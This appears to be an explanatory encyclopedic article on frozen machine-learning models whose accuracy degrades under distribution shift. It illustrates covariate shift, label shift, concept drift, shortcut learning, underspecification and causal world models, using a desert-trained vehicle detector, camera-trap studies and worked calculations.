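# Frozen machine-learning models in changing environments

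## Frozen models and the conditions they were trained for

A frozen model is a machine-learning model whose internal numbers, called weights, do not change while it is in use. Developers train the model on a collection of examples, test it, and then deploy it, which is usually called fielding for weapons and military robots. Most machine-learning systems work this way. What they can recognise depends on examples from before deployment, and they work well as long as the conditions of use resemble those examples. But seasons change, lenses wear, manufacturers release new vehicles, and in war the enemy changes its appearance on purpose. Because the weights stay the same, a system can begin to give wrong answers even though no part of it has broken.

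### Training and freezing

A model is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers that training can adjust. For example, a detector might sort pictures from a drone's camera into four categories: civilian truck, military truck, tank, and no vehicle. Its developers gather pictures, all from a desert, and people label each one with the correct category. A training program runs a small batch of pictures through the model and computes the loss, a number that is large when the outputs are far from the labels. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with further batches, many thousands of times.

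Engineers call this supervised learning. EASA's *Concept Paper* (2024), guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, also describes reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises in an environment and receives positive or negative rewards for the effects of its actions. The weights change through this trial and error. Robots often learn their policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, this way.

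Over a collection of n labelled examples, supervised training drives down the average

(1/n) × [ L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

where f is the model, x an input, y its label and L the loss. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, it is a stand-in: developers want a low loss over the whole population from which the examples came, and they can never collect the whole population. Every term in the sum concerns a picture that somebody collected. If all the pictures show desert, no term depends on what the model would output for a truck in snow.

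Once the model performs well enough, the developers save its weights to a file and copy that file to the devices, which then run the model without training it further. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) calls AI that is static in its operating environment "learned AI" and AI that keeps changing there "learning AI".

### From input to output

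The detector receives a picture as a grid of perhaps a million brightness values. The model's first layers use the weights to combine these values into a much shorter list of numbers called the representation, which is the model's internal description of the picture. The last layer turns the representation into a score for each of the four categories, commonly scaled so that the scores add up to one, and the category with the highest score becomes the answer.

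The division is often explicit on small devices. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning on microcontrollers, describes a separate block that first reduces the raw sensor data to a representation. In either design, the weights determine which differences between pictures the representation keeps. Two pictures with the same representation get the same answer, even if what they show on the ground is different.

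### What a low error rate covers

Before deployment, the developers measure the model's error rate on a test set of pictures that were not used in training. *Dive into Deep Learning* calculates from a standard inequality that about 15,000 test examples are enough for 95% confidence that the measured error rate is within one percentage point of the true one. This result holds regardless of how the model works inside, as long as the test examples come from the population the developers want to know about.

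The training distribution is the range of inputs and correct answers, with their frequencies, from which the training data came. A developer who relies on the test result after deployment assumes that the deployment inputs and their correct answers follow the same distribution. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) writes this "no-shift" condition as an equality between the two joint distributions, which means that each pairing of input and correct answer is equally frequent in both. Machine-learning texts usually include the condition in the assumption that data are "independently and identically distributed" (i.i.d.), and much of the standard theory assumes it.

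Call the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q. The average error of a model f under each is

R(f, P) = average of L(f(x), y) over pairs (x, y) from P

R(f, Q) = average of L(f(x), y) over pairs (x, y) from Q

Let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that both averages are error rates. Suppose now that P never produces a picture with snow, while a share s of the pictures under Q have snow in them. Then

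R(f, Q) = (1 − s) × (error rate without snow) + s × (error rate with snow)

A test under P measures the detector's error rate only on pictures without snow, so its error rate on snow pictures could be anything. Suppose the detector errs on 2% of desert pictures, a fifth of the deployment pictures show snow, and the rest are just like the training data. The overall error rate in deployment can lie anywhere from 1.6%, if the detector gets every snow picture right, to 21.6%, if it gets every one wrong. Two detectors at these extremes could agree on every desert picture, so no test under P could tell them apart, however many pictures it used.

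Rare inputs cause a milder form of the same trouble. If one training picture in a thousand has snow, failing on all of them lowers a detector's accuracy under P by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is easy to overlook. Under a Q with 20% snow, the same failure lowers accuracy 200 times as much. If the correct answers have stayed the same, developers can in principle correct for this by multiplying the loss on each training example by the ratio Q(x)/P(x), the factor by which that input has become more or less common. *Dive into Deep Learning* points out that this ratio is infinite for an input that has some probability under Q and none under P. The method can't correct for such inputs because the training data contains no examples of them to reweight.

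The detector may still work in snow. A truck keeps much of its shape, and models often work on inputs outside their training distribution. But the mathematical guarantee no longer applies, and how well a given model does without it has to be tested by experiment. Some assumption about how Q relates to P is also unavoidable. In the textbook's extreme case, all the pictures of cats and dogs stay the same while the correct labels swap, so no method that looks only at inputs could detect the change or respond to it.

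### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. Researchers classify it by what changes and what stays the same, because that determines which remedies can work. In the table, P(y | x) is the probability of each answer given an input, and P(x | y) describes how inputs are distributed within a category.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | The desert-trained vehicle detector |
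|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, P(x) | The correct answer for each input, P(y \| x) | Snow covers the ground; a tank in snow is still a tank |
| Label shift | How common each category is, P(y) | The look of each category, P(x \| y) | Tanks rise from 2% of the pictures to 30% and look as before |
| Concept drift | The correct answer for the same input, P(y \| x) | Possibly everything visible | An army takes over civilian trucks; the same picture now calls for "military truck" |
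| Novel class | A kind of thing appears that no category covers | The model's list of categories | A small uncrewed tracked vehicle drives into view |

Label shift matters wherever a picture is ambiguous, though it seems the most harmless of these because no single picture looks unusual. Suppose that tanks made up 2% of the training pictures, and that a certain blurred shape turned out to be a tank one time in ten. "Not a tank" was then the right bet. If tanks later make up 30% of pictures, and the mix of everything else is unchanged, the odds that the same blur is a tank rise by a factor of 21. It is now a tank seven times in ten, but the frozen detector still answers "not a tank".

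Concept drift can occur without any visible change in the input. The commandeered truck looks the same as it did the month before, and only someone who knows who is driving it can supply the new label. The correct label can also vary by place rather than over time. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of American names for soft drinks, which differ by region, so a translation system would need different answers in different places.

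When an input belongs to a novel class, every answer the detector can give is wrong. Its four scores still add up to one, and one of them is still the highest. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a dog-and-cat classifier that receives a picture of a fox. The fox may share many visible features with a dog, and the classifier can only answer "dog" or "cat".

Snow scenes and uncrewed vehicles can both produce out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those from the training distribution. Label shift and concept drift can occur without any such inputs, in which case a monitor that detects unusual images would miss them.

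The names are less settled than the table suggests. Moreno-Torres and colleagues tried to unify the terminology in 2012, but new terms have appeared since, according to *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), a survey of drift detectors. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) follows a taxonomy with a fourth category, "other shift", for whatever fits none of the other definitions. Tamang and colleagues group novel classes and changed answers together as "semantic shift". Real moves also combine several kinds of shift. A drone unit that transfers from the desert to a northern forest in winter encounters new backgrounds, a different proportion of tanks and probably some unfamiliar vehicles all at once.

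A shift can also exist without any change in the world, if the training data never matched the conditions of use. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a start-up that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took blood from university students instead. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, but by age, hormone levels, diet and many other differences unrelated to the disease. Deploying a model can also cause a shift. The same book gives the hypothetical example of a lender whose model favours applicants in Oxford shoes over applicants in sneakers. Soon all the applicants wear Oxfords, and the shoes no longer predict anything.

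Pavan and colleagues treat the data as stable until deployment, and they also distinguish a single change at deployment from changes that continue afterward. A detector that moves once from desert to forest needs one correction, while one that stays in the forest through four seasons needs several, because a correction made in spring may be useless by autumn.

### Fixed weights and changing behaviour

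A system with frozen weights can still give different outputs for the same input if it also uses a record of what came before, as many systems do. If the vehicle detector keeps its results from the last few seconds, it can go on labelling a truck correctly while dust hides half of it. Given a single frame of the half-hidden truck and no earlier results, the detector might label it differently, even with the same weights.

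Large language models show this on a bigger scale. Given a few examples of a new pattern in the prompt, they can continue it even if their training data never contained it. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation. It shows that running one of the model's standard building blocks with the examples present is mathematically equivalent to running it without them but with slightly altered weights. The alteration exists only in the calculation, so the stored weights stay the same and the effect ends when the examples leave the prompt. Designers can make the effect last longer by adding a memory outside the weights. In *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs* (2026), this memory accumulates with every conversation while the language model stays frozen.

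Some evidence suggests that memory does not entirely replace training. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares agents that adapt through their context alone with agents that also update their weights. Adding weight updates with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, raised the average result under every scheme for using context that the study tried.

### Why developers freeze models

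The main reason to freeze a model's weights, even when they could be updated as deployment conditions change, is that a test result applies only to the weights that were tested. The calculation with 15,000 examples holds for a fixed model, and its result no longer applies after an update. The FAA bases its approach on this. A designer can assure a static model as part of the design, before flight, and must do so for the whole range of operating conditions expected over the product's life. The designer may collect data in service and train a better version, but that version must pass through safety assurance again. If a model learns in operation, checking each version is impossible, so the assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA regards assuring the learning process as a research topic.

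In Europe, EASA's 2024 *Concept Paper* likewise covers only models that are "frozen" at the time of approval. In November 2025, the agency published a broader proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07 (EASA, 2026). EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that the proposal does not permit continuous learning during certified operations; models learn offline and are updated through controlled, documented changes. The rule is not yet in force. Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported later that year that the proposal was still awaiting the agency's responses.

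Approval often applies to a model's exact file. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) observes that benchmark reports, certifications and fleets of devices all identify a released model by its exact bits, so ordinary retraining produces a different product. For models that store their weights in coarse steps, the paper proposes writing new knowledge into the gaps between the steps, so that rounding the altered weights gives back the released file exactly. This preserves the file's identity and makes the update easy to withdraw. The method is unlikely to satisfy a safety regulator by itself, because the running model gives new answers that the original certification did not test.

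Models are also frozen because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The microcontrollers in the survey by Pavan and colleagues have working memory on the order of megabytes and draw less than half a watt. A frozen model's weights can sit in cheap permanent storage, whereas learning on the device needs enough working memory to hold the adjustable weights, the intermediate results of the calculation and a buffer of recent examples at the same time. A drone or a missile can carry a larger computer than a wearable sensor can, but the larger computer adds weight, produces more heat and shortens battery life.

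Even with ample computing power, a model in the field would lack the labels that ordinary training requires. The loss compares each output with a correct answer, but a detector in flight receives thousands of unlabeled pictures an hour. A patrol that reaches the spot or an analyst who reviews the recording can sometimes identify an object later, but most of the time nobody ever establishes whether a shape under the trees was a truck.

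## How training fixes what a model can tell apart

Even correct labels for every shape under the trees could help a frozen detector only if its representation still distinguished trucks from other things the shapes might be. The last layer cannot use any difference that the earlier layers have discarded.

### What the last layer cannot recover

Write the model as two steps, f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ turns a picture x into its representation and g turns the representation into scores. For two pictures a and b,

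if φ(a) = φ(b), then g(φ(a)) = g(φ(b)) for every possible g

The proof relies only on the fact that a function gives the same output for the same input, so the two pictures still get the same answer if engineers replace g with a much larger network, retrain it on perfect labels or move the threshold at which it reports a tank. Adding randomness to g does not help either, because both pictures then have the same chance of each answer.

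Suppose a model gives pictures of working tanks and burnt-out wrecks the same representation, and 70% of these pictures show working tanks. Even the best possible last layer will get 30% of the pictures wrong. The same limit applies to anything else engineers compute from the representation. A novelty detector, for example, can flag an unfamiliar object only by features included in the representation.

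Two pictures rarely have exactly the same representation, because a representation usually consists of hundreds of decimal numbers. More often, their representations are very close together. A last layer can then separate them only by magnifying a tiny difference, which also magnifies the effects of camera noise and small changes in angle.

Training can produce such a representation without making any mistake by its own standard. A representation suffices for the training distribution P if it predicts the label as well as the whole picture does:

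P(y | φ(x)) = P(y | x) for every picture x that P produces

This condition does not constrain pictures outside P. If the desert collection contains no wrecks, training does nothing to preserve the difference between a wreck and a working tank. The difference may survive by accident, for instance because scorched paint affects a feature that the detector uses for something else. It is more likely to survive in a model that developers first trained on a broad collection of pictures.

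Engineers can check whether the earlier layers, φ, distinguish wrecks from working tanks by keeping those layers fixed and training a new last layer on labelled pictures of both. If the new layer separates the two on pictures it wasn't trained on, retraining the last layer is enough. If even a flexible last layer trained on plenty of examples fails, the earlier weights have to change.

### Shortcuts

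A representation can also keep shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the training data but not in other conditions. Tamang and colleagues explain that models that minimise average loss readily pick up shortcuts and may miss features causally related to the label. The loss depends only on how well a feature predicts the label, whatever the reason.

Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the deployment. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The ink remains good evidence if doctors keep marking suspicious lesions before photographing them, but the classifier loses its best clue if it has to screen unmarked skin.

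A small calculation shows why a well-trained model can prefer the less durable feature. Suppose that half of the training pictures contain a vehicle, and that a detector can use two clues, shape and background. The shape agrees with the correct label in 90% of the pictures and the background in 95%, perhaps because the photographers found most of the vehicles on roads. Suppose also that the two clues' errors are independent given the label.

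The best way to combine them is to add up their log-odds, the natural logarithm of how many times more often a clue is right than wrong:

shape: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20

background: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

Each number is positive if its clue points to a vehicle and negative if it does not. The detector reports a vehicle when the sum is above zero.

| Shape suggests | Background suggests | Share of training pictures | Sum | Probability of a vehicle |
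|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Vehicle | 43% | +5.14 | 0.99 |
| No vehicle | Vehicle | 7% | +0.75 | 0.68 |
| Vehicle | No vehicle | 7% | −0.75 | 0.32 |
| No vehicle | No vehicle | 43% | −5.14 | 0.01 |

Because 2.94 is larger than 2.20, the detector follows the background whenever the two clues conflict. It is right 95% of the time, and no other rule based on these clues does better on the training distribution. A rule that used shape alone would be right 90% of the time, so a developer who compared the two on an ordinary test set would reject the shape-only rule.

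When the detector is moved to a place where the background always suggests "no vehicle", such as open fields without roads, it gives a vehicle with the right shape a probability of about 0.32 and one with a misleading shape less than 0.01. Both are below one half, so the detector misses every vehicle. If half of the pictures there still contain vehicles, its accuracy is 50%, while the rejected shape-only rule remains 90% accurate.

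Changing only the last step can still repair this detector. Lowering its threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 makes it report every vehicle-shaped object in the new place and brings its accuracy back to 90%, although someone needs labelled pictures from there to know that the change is right. A second detector uses the background and ignores shape. It gives the same answer as the first on every training picture, so its accuracy there is also 95%. In the new place, however, all pictures have the same representation, so no threshold can separate them. Accuracy on the training distribution can't distinguish the two detectors, though a loss that scores probabilities rather than answers would favour the first.

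More pictures from the same source would not change the weights of 2.20 and 2.94, but a different mix of pictures would. If developers added enough pictures of empty roads and of vehicles in fields to lower the background's reliability to 85%, its log-odds would fall to 1.73, and the model would follow shape when the two cues conflict.

### The story of the tank detector

In one version of the best-known story about a shortcut, retold in the blog post *Detecting Tanks* (2015), US Army researchers collected 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees without tanks. They trained a neural network on half of each set, and it classified the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then ran its own tests, and the network did no better than chance. The researchers had taken the tank photographs on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy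 days from sunny ones. Testing on the held-back photographs could not reveal the problem because they had the same split.

The tank story is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a web essay that collects versions of the story, found no original source for any of them. The versions differ on the decade, whether the tanks were American or Soviet, whether the cameras were on the ground or in orbit, and whether the network had learned to detect clouds, shadows or differences in how the film was developed. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, both prominent critics of AI research, called the story a "legend" in a 1992 article. In a book published the same year, Hubert Dreyfus repeated it almost word for word without calling it a legend.

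The most likely origin of the tank story is a question from an audience member. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin described the exchange in an email, which a commenter reproduced on the discussion page *machine learning and unintended consequences*. He recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where a speaker presented a network that could detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. In the email, he does not mention anyone testing this suggestion.

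The essay conjectures that the talk was about Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall's project at the electronics company Philco in the early 1960s, which aimed to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Their system probably didn't use brightness as a shortcut, because the project's preparatory work included a step that removed absolute brightness from the pictures. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Their classification would explain why no published result ever contradicted the rumour.

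The essay also argues that the story exaggerates the danger for modern networks. Developers routinely brighten, darken, crop and recolour their training images, and they usually start from a model that has already learned to detect edges and shapes from a large collection of images. These practices make overall brightness a poor shortcut for recognising an object, but they do less to stop a model from relying on a background that regularly appears with the object.

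Real cases exist, and the essay quotes a first-hand account of one that closely resembles the legend. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich had students photograph 54 classes of insects preserved in vials of alcohol. The vials were in boxes sorted by class, so the students photographed one class at a time. The alcohol formed bubbles, in patterns that varied from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the pixels that influenced its answers showed that it was using the bubbles rather than the insects. Dietterich advised randomising the order of such work even without knowing which influences need controlling.

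### Animals at new camera locations

Controlled measurements show more reliably than anecdotes how much worse a model performs in a new place. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports an early and influential set, made with pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that heat or motion triggers when an animal passes. Each camera's pictures have nearly the same background, and no photographer chooses the scene.

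The researchers used 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with labels for 15 kinds of animal. They trained on pictures taken at ten of the locations on even-numbered days and kept those from odd-numbered days for testing. They used nine other locations only to test the model on new places, and the last one to help choose when to stop training. Because all the cameras were in one region, the same species appeared at both the training locations and the new ones.

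The classifier was Inception-v3, a standard image network at the time, pretrained on a large general image collection. It misidentified the animal in 19.06% of pictures from familiar locations and 41.04% of pictures from new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so label shift probably does not explain the difference.

To reduce the influence of the background, the researchers also trained and tested a classifier on pictures cropped to a box around the animal. The error rates fell to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones. Cropping removed more than half of the errors in both settings, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. Reliance on scenery can't be the whole explanation, although a box still includes a little background. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differ between locations.

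When Beery and colleagues trained on all the available pictures from each location instead of a quarter of them, accuracy on cropped images of animals at new locations rose only from 80.6% to 83.4%. Going from two training locations to ten also made little difference, though they expected that a much larger number would narrow the gap between familiar and new locations. From the trend across species, they estimated that a classifier needed about 10,000 examples of a species to have the same error rate at new locations as it had at familiar ones with 500.

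Detecting an animal transferred better than identifying its species. The average precision of a separate detector, which only had to draw a box around any animal, fell at new locations by about six or seven points from 77%. When the researchers combined the frames that a camera takes at each trigger, the loss shrank to less than one point. A moving system that takes many pictures of the same object may also benefit, but extra frames help less if they all contain the same misleading background.

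These tests kept the region constant, and accuracy can fall further when the region changes. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) reported in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* that accuracy sometimes dropped "catastrophically" in a new region, where models face both new backgrounds and previously unseen species. Researchers are still working on the problem, though the models of 2018 are long out of date. *WildIng* (2026), a method for transferring wildlife recognition between regions, uses the same American pictures alongside a collection from the African savanna.

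### Equal scores, different features

In the calculation with shape and background, the training data favoured the background. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. The most accurate model on the training distribution has to use the misleading feature, so every well-trained model should fail in the same way. They mainly study a different problem, underspecification, in which a training procedure can return many models that score equally well on the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. Some of those models may be good, but the procedure has no way to select them.

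They illustrate this with a standard model of epidemics. If β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is how long the infection lasts, the number of infected people I changes at the rate

dI/dt = β × (S/N) × I − I/D

where S of the N people in the population are still susceptible. Early on, almost everybody is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts reveal this difference but not the two values behind it.

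For example, β = 1.3 per day with D = 1 day and β = 0.4 per day with D = 10 days both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But the first epidemic peaks with about 3% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 40%. The forecast can depend on the values at which the fitting program starts.

Neural networks have many more adjustable numbers, and training starts them at random values. To measure the effect, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines those starting values and the other random choices in training. They were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pictures, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points.

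The researchers then tested all 50 models on altered versions of the test pictures. On heavily pixelated ones, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times the spread on ordinary pictures. Accuracy on ordinary pictures gave almost no indication of which models would do well on altered ones, and a model's accuracy on one kind of alteration was a poor predictor of its accuracy on another. On ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions, two models gave different answers for 51% of the pictures on average, compared with about 25% for ordinary pictures of the same categories.

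A larger model with broader training did better, but the problem remained. The researchers repeated the test with 30 versions of BiT, a network first trained on about 300 million images. Their accuracy on pixelated pictures averaged 55.5%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. On pictures with altered contrast, however, the standard deviation was 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for the ResNet-50 copies.

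An experiment with language models provides stronger evidence than differences in accuracy do that models can use different features. Researchers produced 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, by varying the random seeds, and trained them to judge how similar two sentences are in meaning. All of them did about equally well on the ordinary test, but they relied on a gender shortcut to very different degrees. The researchers measured this by comparing how similar each version rated a sentence about a profession, such as doctor, to the same sentence about a man or a woman. The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some versions and only 0.3 in others.

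The same thing happened in a medical system intended for real use. Ten versions of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting values of their final round of training. Their accuracy varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the versions had nearly the same calibration (how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right) on all four familiar camera types, but clearly different calibration on the fifth. A hospital that validated one version could not assume that a retrained copy would behave the same with a new camera.

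To fix a structural failure, where the training data favour the shortcut, developers have to change the data or accept a lower score on the ordinary test. If the data instead leave the choice open, a better model may exist that scores just as well on that test, but developers need further tests to find it. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) Acquisition and Policy Implications* (Novak, 2021), a paper on US defence purchasing, describes one expensive way to do this, which is to train many models and keep the one that does best on realistic stress tests. This approach may be limited, because success with one alteration did not predict success with another among the 50 image classifiers. Choosing the best model for blurred pictures may not help with snowy ones.

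### Large pretrained models

Many vision models that developers now build on have learned from hundreds of millions or billions of images. A broad collection includes more cows on beaches and more boats on trailers, so it should weaken many shortcuts. But the associations between objects and their usual backgrounds remain, because most cows in the images are still on grass.

Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, measured what remains. For two kinds of object a and b, they calculated how much more often the two share a photograph than chance would predict:

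ln[ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ] / −ln P(a, b)

The result lies between −1, for pairs that never occur together, and 1, for pairs that always do. Toasters score high with microwaves and low with cars. For each kind of object, the researchers then compared a model's performance on photographs where the other objects were typical and where they were atypical.

All five families of models tested, from specialised object detectors to language models that accept images, performed worse when the accompanying objects were unusual, by between 5.4 and 11.0 percentage points. The drop was smaller in larger models but did not disappear, and more pretraining data did not reduce it. These losses are much smaller than the collapse in the shape-and-background calculation, so the models evidently get much of their evidence from the object itself.

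Photographs with odd combinations of objects may also be harder for other reasons, such as clutter. Gairola and colleagues therefore generated 5,523 artificial scenes, controlling the layout and the number of accompanying objects. Some scenes paired objects that never occur together in the real photographs. The gap also appeared in the artificial scenes, and tests with human viewers indicated that flaws in the images did not cause it.

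During training, they pasted objects onto backgrounds where such objects rarely appear. This makes the background a less reliable clue, much as changing the mix of pictures would lower its reliability from 95% to 85%. It cut the gap by up to 23 points on the artificial scenes but by at most 1.6 points on real photographs, without lowering overall performance. Another approach is to remove the scenery before the model can use it. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) does this for robots by masking the less relevant parts of the camera image, and notes that shortcuts have received little attention in robotics.

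Models that answer questions about images have the same weakness. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started from 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. They used GPT-4o and human reviewers to look for errors that a misleading feature could explain. For example, an umbrella might lead a model to report rain in a sunny scene. They generated images with and without each suspected feature and kept a case only if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. This left 124 kinds of misleading association.

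All 15 models in the study scored below random guessing on the original questions. This result overstates the problem, because the researchers selected questions that a strong model got wrong. The generated images give a somewhat fairer comparison, particularly for models that played no part in the selection. OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 50% of the questions about generated images when the misleading feature was present, compared with 85% of ordinary questions from the same sources. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 37% and 79%. All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the results do not show how often such features occur in everyday use.

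Warning the models helped somewhat. When the prompt told GPT-4o to look for misleading features first, its accuracy on the original questions rose from 16% to 42%. Retraining had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated images for some of the associations and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the new associations rose from 35% to 78%, so what it learned wasn't limited to the associations in its training images.

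*MVI-Bench* (2025), another test of misleading images, attributes part of the difficulty to training that supplies the correct answer but not the reason for it. When it is raining, a model that answers "rain" because of the umbrella gets the same credit as one that relies on the sky. Changing this lowered the retrained Qwen model's overall performance by 14%. The researchers take the drop as a sign that models' ordinary success depends partly on shortcuts.

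## What a model must know to keep working when its environment changes

Removing shortcuts from a representation takes away evidence that would fail later, but leaves open what the representation should contain instead. Several mathematical results show what a system must have learned if it performs well in some range of conditions. The answers depend heavily on each result's definition of good performance.

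### The good regulator theorem

The earliest result comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that reacts to events in a system, as an airport's control tower reacts to the positions of aircraft. Write S for the state of the system, R for the regulator's response and Z for the outcome, which depends on both. Regulation succeeds, by their definition, if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measured this by the entropy of the outcomes:

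H(Z) = −[ p(z₁) log p(z₁) + p(z₂) log p(z₂) + … ]

The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. According to the theorem, the simplest regulator that reaches the lowest possible entropy responds to each state in one fixed way, so R = h(S) for some function h.

To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes chooses a response that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, so this regulator is not optimal. An optimal regulator can vary its response to a given state only when this does not change the outcome, and the simplest one always responds to the same state in the same way.

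This result is much weaker than the paper's title implies. Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because its responses follow the system's states through h, but h may discard nearly everything about those states. According to Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), an optimal regulator only has to behave as if it reconstructed the system's state internally. A reader's comment on that post describes a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that fights the rubbish succeeds only on some days, so the outcome varies. A regulator that does nothing makes the outcome certain, and it qualifies as a model of the city because doing nothing is a constant function of the city's state.

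*A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) concludes that such a permissive definition provides no evidence that internal models are necessary. The insect classifier that relied on bubbles would pass the same test, because it always gave the same answer to the same picture.

The proof in Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper assumes that the frequencies of the system's states stay constant. They note that if the frequencies change slowly, the best h changes with them, and the model must change when the system does. They do not examine whether a single fixed model could hold enough knowledge to cover the changes in advance.

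### Two worlds with the same data

Training data alone may not supply that knowledge, as a small example shows. Let X = 1 if a cleared track runs through a patch of forest, and Y = 1 if a vehicle is there. In past records, 40% of the patches have both a track and a vehicle, 40% have neither, 10% have only a track and 10% have only a vehicle, so X and Y agree 80% of the time.

These records fit two possible worlds. In the first, X causes Y, because drivers look for tracks and follow them. In the second, Y causes X, because vehicles flatten the undergrowth wherever they go. Now engineers clear a track through every patch, which sets X to 1 regardless of Y. In the first world, drivers follow the new tracks, so the probability of a vehicle rises to 0.8. In the second, the new tracks don't affect where drivers go, so the probability stays at 0.5.

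Suppose a patrol gains 0.4 if it finds a vehicle and loses 0.6 if it does not. The expected gain is p − 0.6, where p is the probability of a vehicle, so a patrol is worth sending only if p is above 0.6. After the engineers' work, each patrol gains 0.2 on average in the first world and loses 0.1 in the second. The old records are identical in both worlds, so a model trained on them makes the same choice in both, and that choice is wrong in one of them.

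Decision theorists measure such mistakes by regret:

δ = (expected payoff of the best policy) − (expected payoff of the agent's policy)

Always sending a patrol has a regret of 0 in the first world and 0.1 in the second. Never sending one has a regret of 0.2 in the first and 0 in the second. Sending one at random two times out of three has a regret of about 0.067 in both, which is the lowest worst-case regret possible for a policy based on the old records alone.

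The direction of cause also determines which kind of distribution shift the engineers produce. The pictures show tracks everywhere in both worlds. In the first world, this is a covariate shift, because a track still means an 80% chance of a vehicle. In the second, it is concept drift, because that chance falls to 50%.

### What robust agents must have learned

A causal model contains the missing information. In its standard form, a causal Bayesian network, it consists of a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. The probability of any combination of values is the product

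P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | causes of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | causes of vₙ)

To predict the effect of forcing a variable to a value, we delete that variable's factor and keep the others. The first forest has the factors P(x) and P(y | x). Deleting P(x) and setting x to 1 leaves P(y | x = 1), so the probability of a vehicle is 0.8. The second forest has the factors P(y) and P(x | y). Deleting P(x | y) leaves P(y), so the probability is 0.5.

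Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent needs an approximate causal model to perform well across a large enough set of shifts. Their set contains all "local interventions" and random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting it to a constant, moving an object by a fixed distance or turning every yes into a no. If an agent's regret is at most δ under every shift in the set, its choices determine an approximate causal model of the variables that influence the payoff. For small δ, the errors in that model's probabilities grow at most in proportion to δ, and at zero regret the model is exact. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

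The proof infers probabilities from the agent's decisions. For example, a planning program might always make the best decision about patrols when told how the forest has changed. An outsider wants to find p, the probability of a vehicle after engineers clear a track. The outsider tells the program that engineers clear a track with probability q, and that otherwise the army removes every vehicle. The probability of a vehicle is now q × p, and the program sends a patrol only if this is above 0.6. The outsider lowers q from 1 until the decision changes. If it changes at q = 0.75, then p = 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8.

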